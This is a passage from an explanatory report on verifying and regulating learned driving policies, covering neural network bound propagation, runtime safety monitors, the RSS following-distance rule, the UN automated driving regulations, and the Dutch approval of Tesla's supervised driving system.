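The risk estimate can also include the possibility that the whole safety case is wrong. Most of the risk then comes from that possibility, as it does with claims that a policy is nearly perfect. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the crossing case, which puts the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 encounters, and thinks the car could fail once in 100 encounters if the case is wrong. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one failure in 900 encounters. The case itself provides no support for the assessor's 1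 in 100 estimate.

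## Mathematical proofs and independent runtime monitors

Scenario tests and road miles show how a car behaved in the situations it met. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has tried. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the policy's outputs while the car is moving and overrides unsafe ones, so it may prevent a crash even in a situation nobody foresaw. Neither method requires anyone to explain why the policy drives as it does.

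### Pushing a range through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs instead of a single input. It uses the network's weights to calculate the range of values each neuron could produce, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. If the output range lies within a safe limit, every input in the original range produces a safe output.

Take a toy steering network with two neurons, A and B. Its only input, s, is the thickness of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense):

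A = max(0, 2s − 1)

B = max(0, s)

steering = A − B

The correct steering value is 0, straight ahead, and anything between −0.6 and 0.6 is safe. A and B are both 0 in clear air and both 1 in dense fog, so the steering is 0 in both conditions. A tester who tried only these two would find nothing wrong. But at s = 0.5, A is 0 and B is 0.5, so the steering is −0.5, its largest error.

Bound propagation limits this error without trying any particular fog. As s goes from 0 to 1, A and B can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the steering must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This is true but too loose to prove the network safe, because it allows for A being 0 while B is 1, which no value of s produces. Dividing the fog into narrower ranges and bounding each one separately gives a tighter result:

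| Number of ranges | Lowest possible steering | Highest possible steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 16 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| True values | −0.5 | 0 |

With 16 ranges, the bounds fall inside the safe limit, which proves the network safe in every thickness of fog. CROWN, an established algorithm, bounds each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, so it accounts for how A and B change together and would find the true values from two ranges.

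Bounds like these can be wider than the true range but never narrower, so a successful proof is conclusive for the inputs it covers. A proof may fail simply because the bounds were too loose.

### Four steering networks in a simulator

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied CROWN to networks that steer a simulated car from one front camera. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The calculation takes more compute for larger networks, so they first trained a larger "teacher" for each road and then trained smaller networks to imitate it.

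They needed a range of images to verify. Letting every pixel vary independently would not work, because a range wide enough to include a night-time image would also include countless images that no camera could form. They instead captured each scene from exactly the same position in clear conditions and in a disturbed one, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image)

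The whole range then depends on one number, as in the toy network.

The safe limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error makes the car drift by:

drift = (speed² × time²) / (2 × wheelbase) × steering error

At 20 mph, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees takes the car across the 0.668-metre margin in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds based on how much steering error made the car leave its lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial road.

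They bounded how far each disturbance could shift the steering from its clear-weather value, averaged over a lap, because an error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. On the arterial road, the average covered 133 camera positions, and the blend could have a different strength at each. They also drove each network in the simulator:

| Network | Neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
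| Highway, trained in clear weather | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, trained in clear weather | 50,944 | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, trained in all conditions | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

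In all five cases where the proof succeeded, the car stayed in its lane. Each calculation took a few minutes, about as long as the drive, but covered far more possibilities. Trying just ten strengths at each of the 133 positions would mean 10¹³³ combinations. Developers could also repeat the calculation for every new version of the software, but they can't drive hundreds of millions of miles for each one.

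The arterial network trained in clear weather shows why the intermediate strengths matter. At full strength, fog and low sun shifted its average steering by 0.69 and 0.37 of the permitted amount, so a calculation restricted to the captured images would have passed it. At intermediate strengths, the shift reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed under conditions between the test cases.

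That conclusion probably goes too far. The car left its lane in the researchers' full-strength tests, where the calculated shift was within the limit, so the intermediate images cannot have caused those failures. Ordinary test drives had also found both failures. The fog figure exceeds the limit so narrowly that reducing the 1.85-second constant by 1% would bring it back within range. The low-sun result is better evidence of a hidden weakness, but the researchers have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths to confirm it.

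The arterial network trained in all conditions had the opposite problem. It stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the researchers found that varying a condition's strength along the road in certain patterns pushed its average steering to about 1.2 times the limit. The simulator applies each condition evenly, so no test drive could have produced these patterns. Real fog comes in patches, but it is extremely unlikely to have the worst possible strength at every position.

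Even a successful proof covers less than it may seem to. In low sun, the car steered by this network drifted 2.19 feet (0.668 metres) from the centre of the lane. The proof limited only how much the low sun added to the steering error. It didn't cover the drift of up to 1.30 feet that already occurred in clear weather.

### How far the proofs are from a real car

All of this happened in the CARLA simulator, at a constant 20 mph, with networks that controlled only the steering. The researchers excluded the arterial road's two intersections. They also excluded rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

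The blends may also not behave like real weather. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard equation for fog, which produced images fairly similar to the simulator's but changed the network's steering far more than the simulator's fog did. A half-strength blend could have the same fault, since half as much fog may not look like an average of a clear image and a foggy one. Pairs of real photographs would not easily solve this, because two drives along the same road differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather.

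Network size is a larger obstacle. Even the teacher networks, which the researchers never verified, have only about 107,000 neurons each and, judging by their layout, about 250,000 weights. A driving model with a billion weights is about 4,000 times larger. Current models also have many more layers than the verified networks, which have five each. Ghalan and colleagues found that greater depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider for the same number of neurons. They see the method as a complement to simulation and one part of a safety case.

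### Why a simple monitor can multiply reliability

When a policy is too large to verify, engineers can put a much simpler program, called a runtime monitor, between it and the car's controls. The policy proposes a path, and the monitor checks it against a few rules. If the path breaks one, the monitor substitutes a safer action such as braking.

Littlewood and Rushby explain that multiplying the failure rates of two complex systems doesn't give the rate at which both fail together. Some situations are hard for both, so a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. If the policy and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations, they are likely to fail together more often than once in a million.

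Their solution is to use the probability that the monitor is perfect, in the sense that applied to aircraft software, instead of its failure rate. Whether the monitor contains a dangerous fault doesn't depend on the situation the car is in. If it has no such fault, it catches every failure it should. If it has one, they assume the worst, which is that it misses every failure. The result is:

rate of dangerous failures ≤ policy's failure rate × P(monitor imperfect)

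Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The upper bound is then one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Nobody has to understand the policy's weights or claim that the policy is perfect. The claim about the monitor is believable if its program is short enough for engineers to prove that it implements its rules.

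Assessors will be unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the monitor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, can be 85% confident that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

Aircraft guidelines already suggest that a system can meet Level A with a main component developed only to Level C, if its monitor is developed to Level A. The draft aviation standard for machine learning covers components only up to Level C, so a learned component might in principle perform a Level A function under a conventional monitor, if regulators agreed.

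This applies only if the monitor is separate from the driving system. According to Guan and colleagues, the research system InterFuser includes safety-oriented constraints, but it was one of the autopilots that passed hard merging tests and then failed easier ones.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

A monitor needs rules precise enough to program. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its simplest rule covers one car following another. The rule allows for a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the minimum gap as:

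gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

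gap = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58 metres

If the gap falls below 58 metres, the monitor makes the car brake at 4 m/s² or more. In this bad case the cars are closest either at the start or when both have stopped, so the proof needs to check only those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) develops formal proofs of this rule and of one for cars driving towards each other.

The rule is exact, but someone has to choose the numbers:

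| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 58 metres |
| The rear car can brake at 6 m/s² | 30 metres |
| The response time is 1 second | 78 metres |
| The front car is really moving at 20 metres per second | 72 metres |

The guarantee is also limited, because RSS aims to ensure only that a car does not cause an accident. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), crashes due to bad decisions could disappear if everyone on the road followed the rules. But a car that follows them can still crash when another driver cuts in recklessly. A road authority would want to know how often such crashes happen, whoever is to blame.

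### Shared perception

The RSS formula takes speeds and distances as given. If the car's only perception system misses a stationary lorry, the policy will drive towards it and the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, M, for failures in equipment that the monitor shares with the main system:

rate of dangerous failures ≤ M + F × P(monitor imperfect)

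F is the rate of all the policy's other failures. Take the earlier figures, with F at one in 10,000 hours and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an imperfect monitor, and suppose shared perception causes one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

Perception now accounts for 99% of the remaining risk, so improving the monitor further would make almost no difference. Littlewood and Rushby expected good design to keep M small in aircraft systems. That is harder in a car, where perception is one of the main reasons for using machine learning.

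Engineers could give the monitor its own radar or lidar. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI, so the monitor may also need a learned component, different from the main system's. An assessor could hardly claim that such a monitor is probably perfect. Its failures might then coincide with the policy's, so the assessor could no longer justify multiplying the two figures.

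In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in simulation that retraining a learned controller to be safer could make its safety monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe overall. For example, suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and the monitor catches 95. After retraining, the controller makes only 40 over the same distance, but these are unusual ones and the monitor catches 30. Uncaught mistakes have doubled from 5 to 10. Developers therefore have to test each new version of the controller together with its monitor.

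### False alarms and unsafe stops

In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls and rolled violently. A monitor classified any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so the real readings were treated as a data connection fault and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, but its rule was a poor indicator of the fault it was supposed to detect.

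Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. On an Airbus A340 flying to London in February 2005, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. An independent device measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

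A car faces the same trade-off. At 90 km/h, a driver who leaves a two-second gap is 50 metres behind the next car, which is too close under the 58-metre rule. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the larger gap, and the monitor would brake each time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required responses can be uncomfortable and waste fuel. They can also endanger the vehicle behind. Suppose a monitor prevents one crash per million miles but brakes unnecessarily every 10,000 miles, and one in 50 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision. It would cause two crashes for each one it prevented, although the crashes it caused would probably be less severe.

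Stopping is also not always safe. In an aircraft, a monitor usually turns a malfunction into a loss of function because, as Rushby explains, other systems ignore the faulty one. Another engine or computer can often take over. If a car's monitor rejects its only driving policy in the middle lane of a motorway, the car still has to get somewhere safe. Braking to a halt in that lane, or on a railway crossing, may be worse than continuing. A fallback that can find a gap and reach the hard shoulder needs its own perception and planning, and this added capability makes it less plausible that the fallback is perfect.

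It would help if monitors acted earlier. The safety-argument templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. An environment guard that detected thickening fog could end the trip at the next exit, long before a behaviour guard had to brake.

### Hand-written limits and learned judgement

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that nobody can understand AI as fully as a critical component requires. Developers should therefore trust it as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional software. In their 2025 paper, they say that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy "typically provides little credible assurance". They want policymakers to require or reward external monitoring in high-risk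 uses.

The argument against relying on monitors is that their limits are hand-written rules, which learned policies were meant to replace. A human driver merging into dense traffic may accept a gap far below 58 metres because the driver behind has slowed to let them in. A learned policy might pick up the same cue from the camera images, but a rule based on speeds and distances cannot use it. A monitor with strict limits will interrupt good driving, but limits loose enough to allow everything a skilled driver does will also allow many mistakes. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

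This objection is strong against a monitor meant to judge the quality of the driving, but weaker against one that intervenes only when the car is about to hit something and braking could still prevent it. Such a monitor would rarely interrupt a good driver, and engineers could state exactly what it guarantees. But it would not help the car decide whether a person holding a stop sign is a pedestrian or a construction worker, so evidence about that kind of judgement still has to come from testing the policy.

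A monitor this limited would still need to detect solid objects in the car's path. Bound propagation might work on a small network that has its own sensor and is trained only for that task, even though it does not work on the driving policy. The developers would first have to describe the range of objects and conditions mathematically, which is much harder than blending two images of an empty lane.

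## How governments approve driving systems they cannot fully inspect

Tests, proofs, monitors and safety cases all leave some doubt about a learned driving policy. In the European Union (EU), a government authority decides whether that doubt is small enough for the car to go on sale, while in the United States the manufacturer decides.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority tests and approves a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. American manufacturers instead certify for themselves that each model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards, by enforcing the standards and investigating defects.

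If a type-approval authority suspects that a new car often fails to yield at crossings, it can withhold approval until the manufacturer has dealt with the problem. NHTSA would usually have to wait until the car was on the road, then show that it had a defect or broke a standard.

The two systems also need different kinds of rules. A manufacturer can certify its own car only if the rule is clear enough for it to tell whether the car passes. US law therefore requires the FMVSS to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A maximum stopping distance meets that requirement, but two competent engineers could examine the same car and disagree about whether it is "free from unreasonable risk". An approval authority can use the vaguer wording if its staff can make that judgement.

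### Two UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each member decides how to bring the regulation into national law.

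Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. An official who helped prepare the rules told the news agency AFP that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks", according to CTV News.

The rules divide the work between manufacturer and authority roughly as follows:

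| | What the manufacturer must do | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run procedures for safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with regular audits | Audit the procedures |
| Operational design domain | Describe the places, roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic the system can handle | Use the description to choose tests |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulator is credible | Judge the test methods and demand demonstrations or more tests |
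| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Assess the argument and run its own tests to check it |
| After sale | Monitor the system, store safety data and report incidents | Review the reports |

Much of the audit concerns whether the right procedures exist. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the authority should check that a manufacturer's safety policy covers five subjects, including safety principles, organisational structure and evidence of the company's commitment to safety. One proposed change would weaken the guidance on training. The earlier wording called for companies to develop and maintain competence through structured training, while the new wording focuses on the "existence and maintenance" of training plans. An auditor can easily check that a plan exists, but its existence is poor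 evidence that staff are competent.

The authority gains more independence by running its own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors choose scenarios based on what the system does, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. They can test inside that domain, at its edge or outside it. An assessor who doubted a car's performance on rainy nights could stage a crossing in those conditions. Assessors may also test in simulation, but only in scenarios the simulator can represent.

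### What could lead to refusal

Every entry in the manufacturer's column is a requirement, so failing any of them should be grounds for refusal. An authority could refuse a manufacturer that had no working process for reporting incidents, whose simulator results didn't match the track tests, or whose safety case left out a known hazard. Refusing a car because it fails to yield too often would be much harder, since the rules set no limit on the rate of such failures.

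The drafters chose this approach deliberately. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and later reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes recording this explanation.

The driving requirements are mostly qualitative. In the January 2026 draft that Sidley analysed, one requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another is that when a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The drafters revised the text before adoption. According to GlobalAutoRegs, most of the late changes were to numbering and punctuation, and the exceptions were amendments on fallback behaviour and data recording.

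The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that the ban on causing collisions is unachievable because it does not allow for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users or the distance a car needs to stop. The ban may also be less strict than it sounds, because testing cannot confirm that a system will never cause a collision. An authority would instead have to decide how small the chance of a collision must be.

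The Alliance also complained that the draft sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. The missing benchmark is a reasonable concern for manufacturers and also for the public, because an authority under pressure could stop testing too early. Despite these objections, the Alliance supported adopting the GTR.

A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific instructions for checking them, as well as instructions for checks that match no requirement. The range of things a car must respond to is also not quite settled. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The change might make little practical difference, because the regulation already describes animal behaviour in as much detail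 as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

### The competent and careful human driver

As a general standard, the rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but nobody has defined this driver in numbers. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they arrived at their own version of this driver and how it accounts for national differences. They may use one or more methods, and no method is presumed better than the others.

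One method uses a reference driver, like the model human driver in Waymo's tests. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the reference driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is:

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 27.7 metres

This reference driver stops in time. If another manufacturer assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, its reference driver needs 34.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. An automated car that hit the pedestrian at 15 km/h would fail when compared with the first driver but pass when compared with the second. Either reaction time could be defensible, depending on how visible the pedestrian was and whether the driver had reason to expect anyone.

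A manufacturer could instead define the behaviour it expects, such as slowing down beside a parked bus, or use crash data from human drivers. The guidance requires manufacturers to select and interpret such data appropriately. This is difficult because, as in Waymo's comparison, the average includes drivers who are neither competent nor careful.

Allowing several methods makes sense, since a model of emergency braking would do little to help judge how a car merges. But the manufacturer both chooses the standard and produces the evidence, and a company that knows its car reacts slowly has a reason to prefer a slow reference driver. The authority therefore has to challenge the choice of driver before it looks at the results. It would help if manufacturers had to commit to a reference driver before testing and show how the results change under a stricter one.

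Consumer groups and manufacturers agree that the standard is hard to apply. Consumer Reports (2026), an American nonprofit that tests products, says the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria, and the Alliance says nobody can currently quantify it. They disagree more about who should check the result. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of each safety case, while the Alliance argues that outside review would not make judgements about a company's processes any less subjective.

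### Which governments require specific tests

The EU already has its own rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which it amended in 2026. They set performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, automated driving is too complex for these alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk and have a safety management system. The European Commission's (2025) guidance on the regulation covers the tests that the approval authority itself must conduct. The EU rules are therefore more specific about testing than Regulation 185, although they also rely on a safety argument.

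The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for road safety, criticised the draft amendment. Under the draft, authorities would approve the criteria for an acceptable level of safety. ETSC argued that regulators should set those levels themselves and manufacturers should show that they meet them. It also pointed out that the draft required cars to anticipate danger but gave no way to verify that they do, and questioned how an authority in one country would check compliance with another country's traffic rules.

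China helped lead the work on GTR 26 and is basing its own mandatory rules on it. China's representative said in January 2026 that the national regulation would include "additional and more detailed provisions", according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Chinese manufacturers will therefore probably have less freedom to decide how to show that a system is safe, although the rules may not set numerical pass marks.

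The United States has the strictest legal demand for objective tests but no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into US law. The Alliance says doing so would be difficult, partly because the UN text requires cars to obey traffic rules. American states and cities write their own rules, many of which call for judgement, so a federal standard could not simply incorporate them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement, a member that cannot adopt a global regulation must tell the UN forum why.

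| Rules | Tests of driving | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Required, but with few fixed methods or pass marks | Whether the safety case shows an acceptable risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Specific tests, including some by the authority | Whether the manufacturer's documents cover what the tests leave out |
| China's national rules | More detailed requirements than GTR 26 | How the safety argument fits those requirements |
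| US federal standards | Objective tests of vehicles, but none of how well an automated system drives | Whether a car already on sale has a safety defect |

NHTSA is working on both kinds of rule. Another NHTSA *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 existing standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. In July 2026, the agency also began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The public comment period is due to close in July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

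In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that an automated car detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does. Such a test would suit US law better than a safety case would, but it would cover only part of what a learned driving policy must do.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

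Until Regulation 185 enters into force, no manufacturer can receive approval under it, so Tesla's supervised driving system is currently a better example of how European authorities assess learned driving software. Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until October 2026, when it changed the name in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving. Under the approval, the driver must supervise the car at all times and be ready to take over immediately, and remains legally responsible.

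The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 by combining two legal routes. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while a person supervises. For features outside that regulation, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the approval is provisional and that other countries then assess the system themselves. Each country can accept the approval for its own roads, and EU member states could vote to extend it to the whole bloc.

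Tesla supported its application with more than 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads, over 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). Its documents covered more than 400 requirements. RDW examined the system for over 18 months on its test track and on public roads.

The road distance, about a million miles, is less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for a claim about reported crashes, and far too little for conclusions about serious injuries or deaths. A supervised test also measures the driver and the system together, because the driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

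Tesla therefore also relies on statistics from its customers' cars. Its public dashboard, *Article 39*, presents six fleet studies and tests on fixed routes in six European cities, and concludes that the system is at least as safe as manual driving. The studies separate results by road type, period and whether the system was in use. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot yet account for every difference in where and how people use the system.

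Differences in driving conditions can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that cars have one crash per million kilometres by day and two at night, whoever is driving. If 90% of the distance driven with the system is by day, compared with 60% of the distance driven manually, the average rates are 1.1 and 1.4 crashes per million kilometres. The system appears to reduce crashes by 21%, although it has no effect. Comparing only motorway driving would not correct this error.

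### What the public could check

Reuters reported that Dutch regulators had released no research or data explaining the approval. RDW's general manager told the news agency, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", as quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Outsiders can examine Tesla's dashboard, but it presents the company's own analysis. Tesla asked RDW to keep the safety file itself sealed, according to Popa (2026), *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

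ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), sent to RDW six days after the approval, argued that the system appeared to go beyond even a forthcoming revision of Regulation 171. In a later letter to ministers, ETSC said no public evidence supported RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC cited independent research that found no benefit from such assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. It added that US authorities were investigating whether the American version runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when it should.

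Another objection is that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety figures, according to a June 2026 Reuters report. The article, The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), describes a Greek regulator who cited a large fall in accidents "from the other side of the Atlantic". Tesla owners emailed Norwegian officials, quoting the company's statistics and urging approval. A Tesla manager apologised for the emails and said they usually do not help.

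After a debate in the Dutch parliament, RDW replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had evaluated data from cars driven in Europe, collected its own data, and used data from recent Tesla models without the system. Comparing cars using the system with recent Teslas without it is fairer than comparing them with older cars of every make, since newer cars have better brakes and crash protection. This answers part of the criticism, but outsiders would need the results to judge whether RDW drew the right conclusion.

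RDW has also weakened its claim about the system's safety. In April it said the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", according to a translation in EVwire's *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands* (2026). In a later statement quoted by EVwire, RDW said "at least as safe". Neither statement compares the system with a careful person driving without it.

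Both statements rest on the system's strict monitoring of the driver. This focus is right, because the driver acts as a runtime monitor for the learned policy. But Popa reports that people have filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep, and that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether the monitoring works. The films don't show how often drivers fall asleep, and the European version may monitor them differently. They are still a good reason to test driver monitoring separately, on tired people who have used the system for months.

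### Speeding and the postponed vote

The clearest dispute has been about speed. The version RDW approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum fell from 75 km/h to 55. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking distance at the maximum fell from 2.25 times the distance at 50 km/h to 1.21 times.

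Regulators can decide whether a car should drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone without understanding its neural network. France, Sweden and Germany all objected to the speeding, and the Belgian campaign group Johanna.be recorded the system driving 50% over the limit. The change to a lower speed margin shows that pressure from other governments can correct a decision by the approving authority. RDW had not initially required the lower margin, despite more than 18 months of testing.

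By late November, 12 of the 27 member states had accepted the system (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 states with 65% of the population. The 12 include Italy but have under a third of the EU's population, so adding three small countries would not be enough. Germany's transport minister supports fast approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026), although Germany had also called the system's old name misleading.

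The committee has repeatedly postponed the vote. It planned only 25 minutes of discussion for its October meeting, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). It then moved the vote from 1 December to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, still described a vote on 15 December as only possible.

### Whether regulators can challenge a manufacturer

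An approval authority can get much better access than the public. RDW drove the car, collected its own data and saw documents that Tesla wanted to keep confidential. Regulation 185 will let authorities examine a safety case and demand more tests. This access is enough to find missing procedures, contradictory evidence and frequent driving errors.

An authority's own tests are not enough to confirm that dangerous behaviour is very rare. RDW conducted more than 1,000 test runs, according to EVwire. If these had been a random sample of ordinary trips and none had gone wrong, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one trip in 330 goes wrong. To assess rarer failures, an authority has to rely on the manufacturer's fleet data and simulations. It therefore needs the raw records, including trips the company excluded, and staff who can recognise a misleading comparison like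 the one between day and night driving.

The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess automated driving across the full range of real situations. It has an interest in avoiding outside review, but the concern is reasonable. Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for authorities, but the UK's representative explained in the January discussions that these apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those in other countries that recognise it. A mistake by one authority could therefore spread to many countries. The EU's process for Tesla at least gives other governments a chance to object before approval covers the whole bloc.

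A carmaker that buys its driving system from a supplier may also know too little about it, because the supplier may want to keep the details secret. The UK has suggested in a paper that authorities could approve the driving system as a separate product, which would give them direct access to the supplier and avoid repeating the assessment for each model of car. It also warned that this could make it unclear who is legally responsible, and that companies might still withhold information.

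Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. They finished a guidance document in November 2026, and a new workshop on using the regulations first met in October. An association of testing companies and the carmakers' international association OICA provide the workshop's secretariat. They have much of the necessary expertise, but regulators will need their own experts if they are to disagree with these organisations.

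The rules for end-to-end systems are the least settled. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the problems these systems raise, decide whether the systems need special requirements, and then amend the rules. Japan said in its paper, as summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, or to find the cause of a crash. The UN had adopted Regulation 185 less than four months before Japan's proposal, so the first approvals may come before governments agree what else to require of end-to-end systems.

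The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers operate an "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and changes to the model. This would avoid the need for special AI tests and for fresh approval of each model update. It would also help an authority establish which data and software version a company used, but it would add process evidence when product evidence is already scarce. Japan's concern about reproducibility suggests a more direct check. The authority could keep some test scenarios secret, run each one several times on the exact version that customers will receive, and compare the results with the safety case. If a car yielded in only nine runs out of ten, the authority could establish that there was a problem without inspecting the model's weights.

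## Monitoring, incidents and retraining after approval

No authority's tests can find failures that happen once in millions of miles, so manufacturers have to keep looking for them once the cars are in use, which is called in-service monitoring. The EU already requires it for driverless vehicles, and UN Regulation 185 will too once it takes effect.

### What the car records

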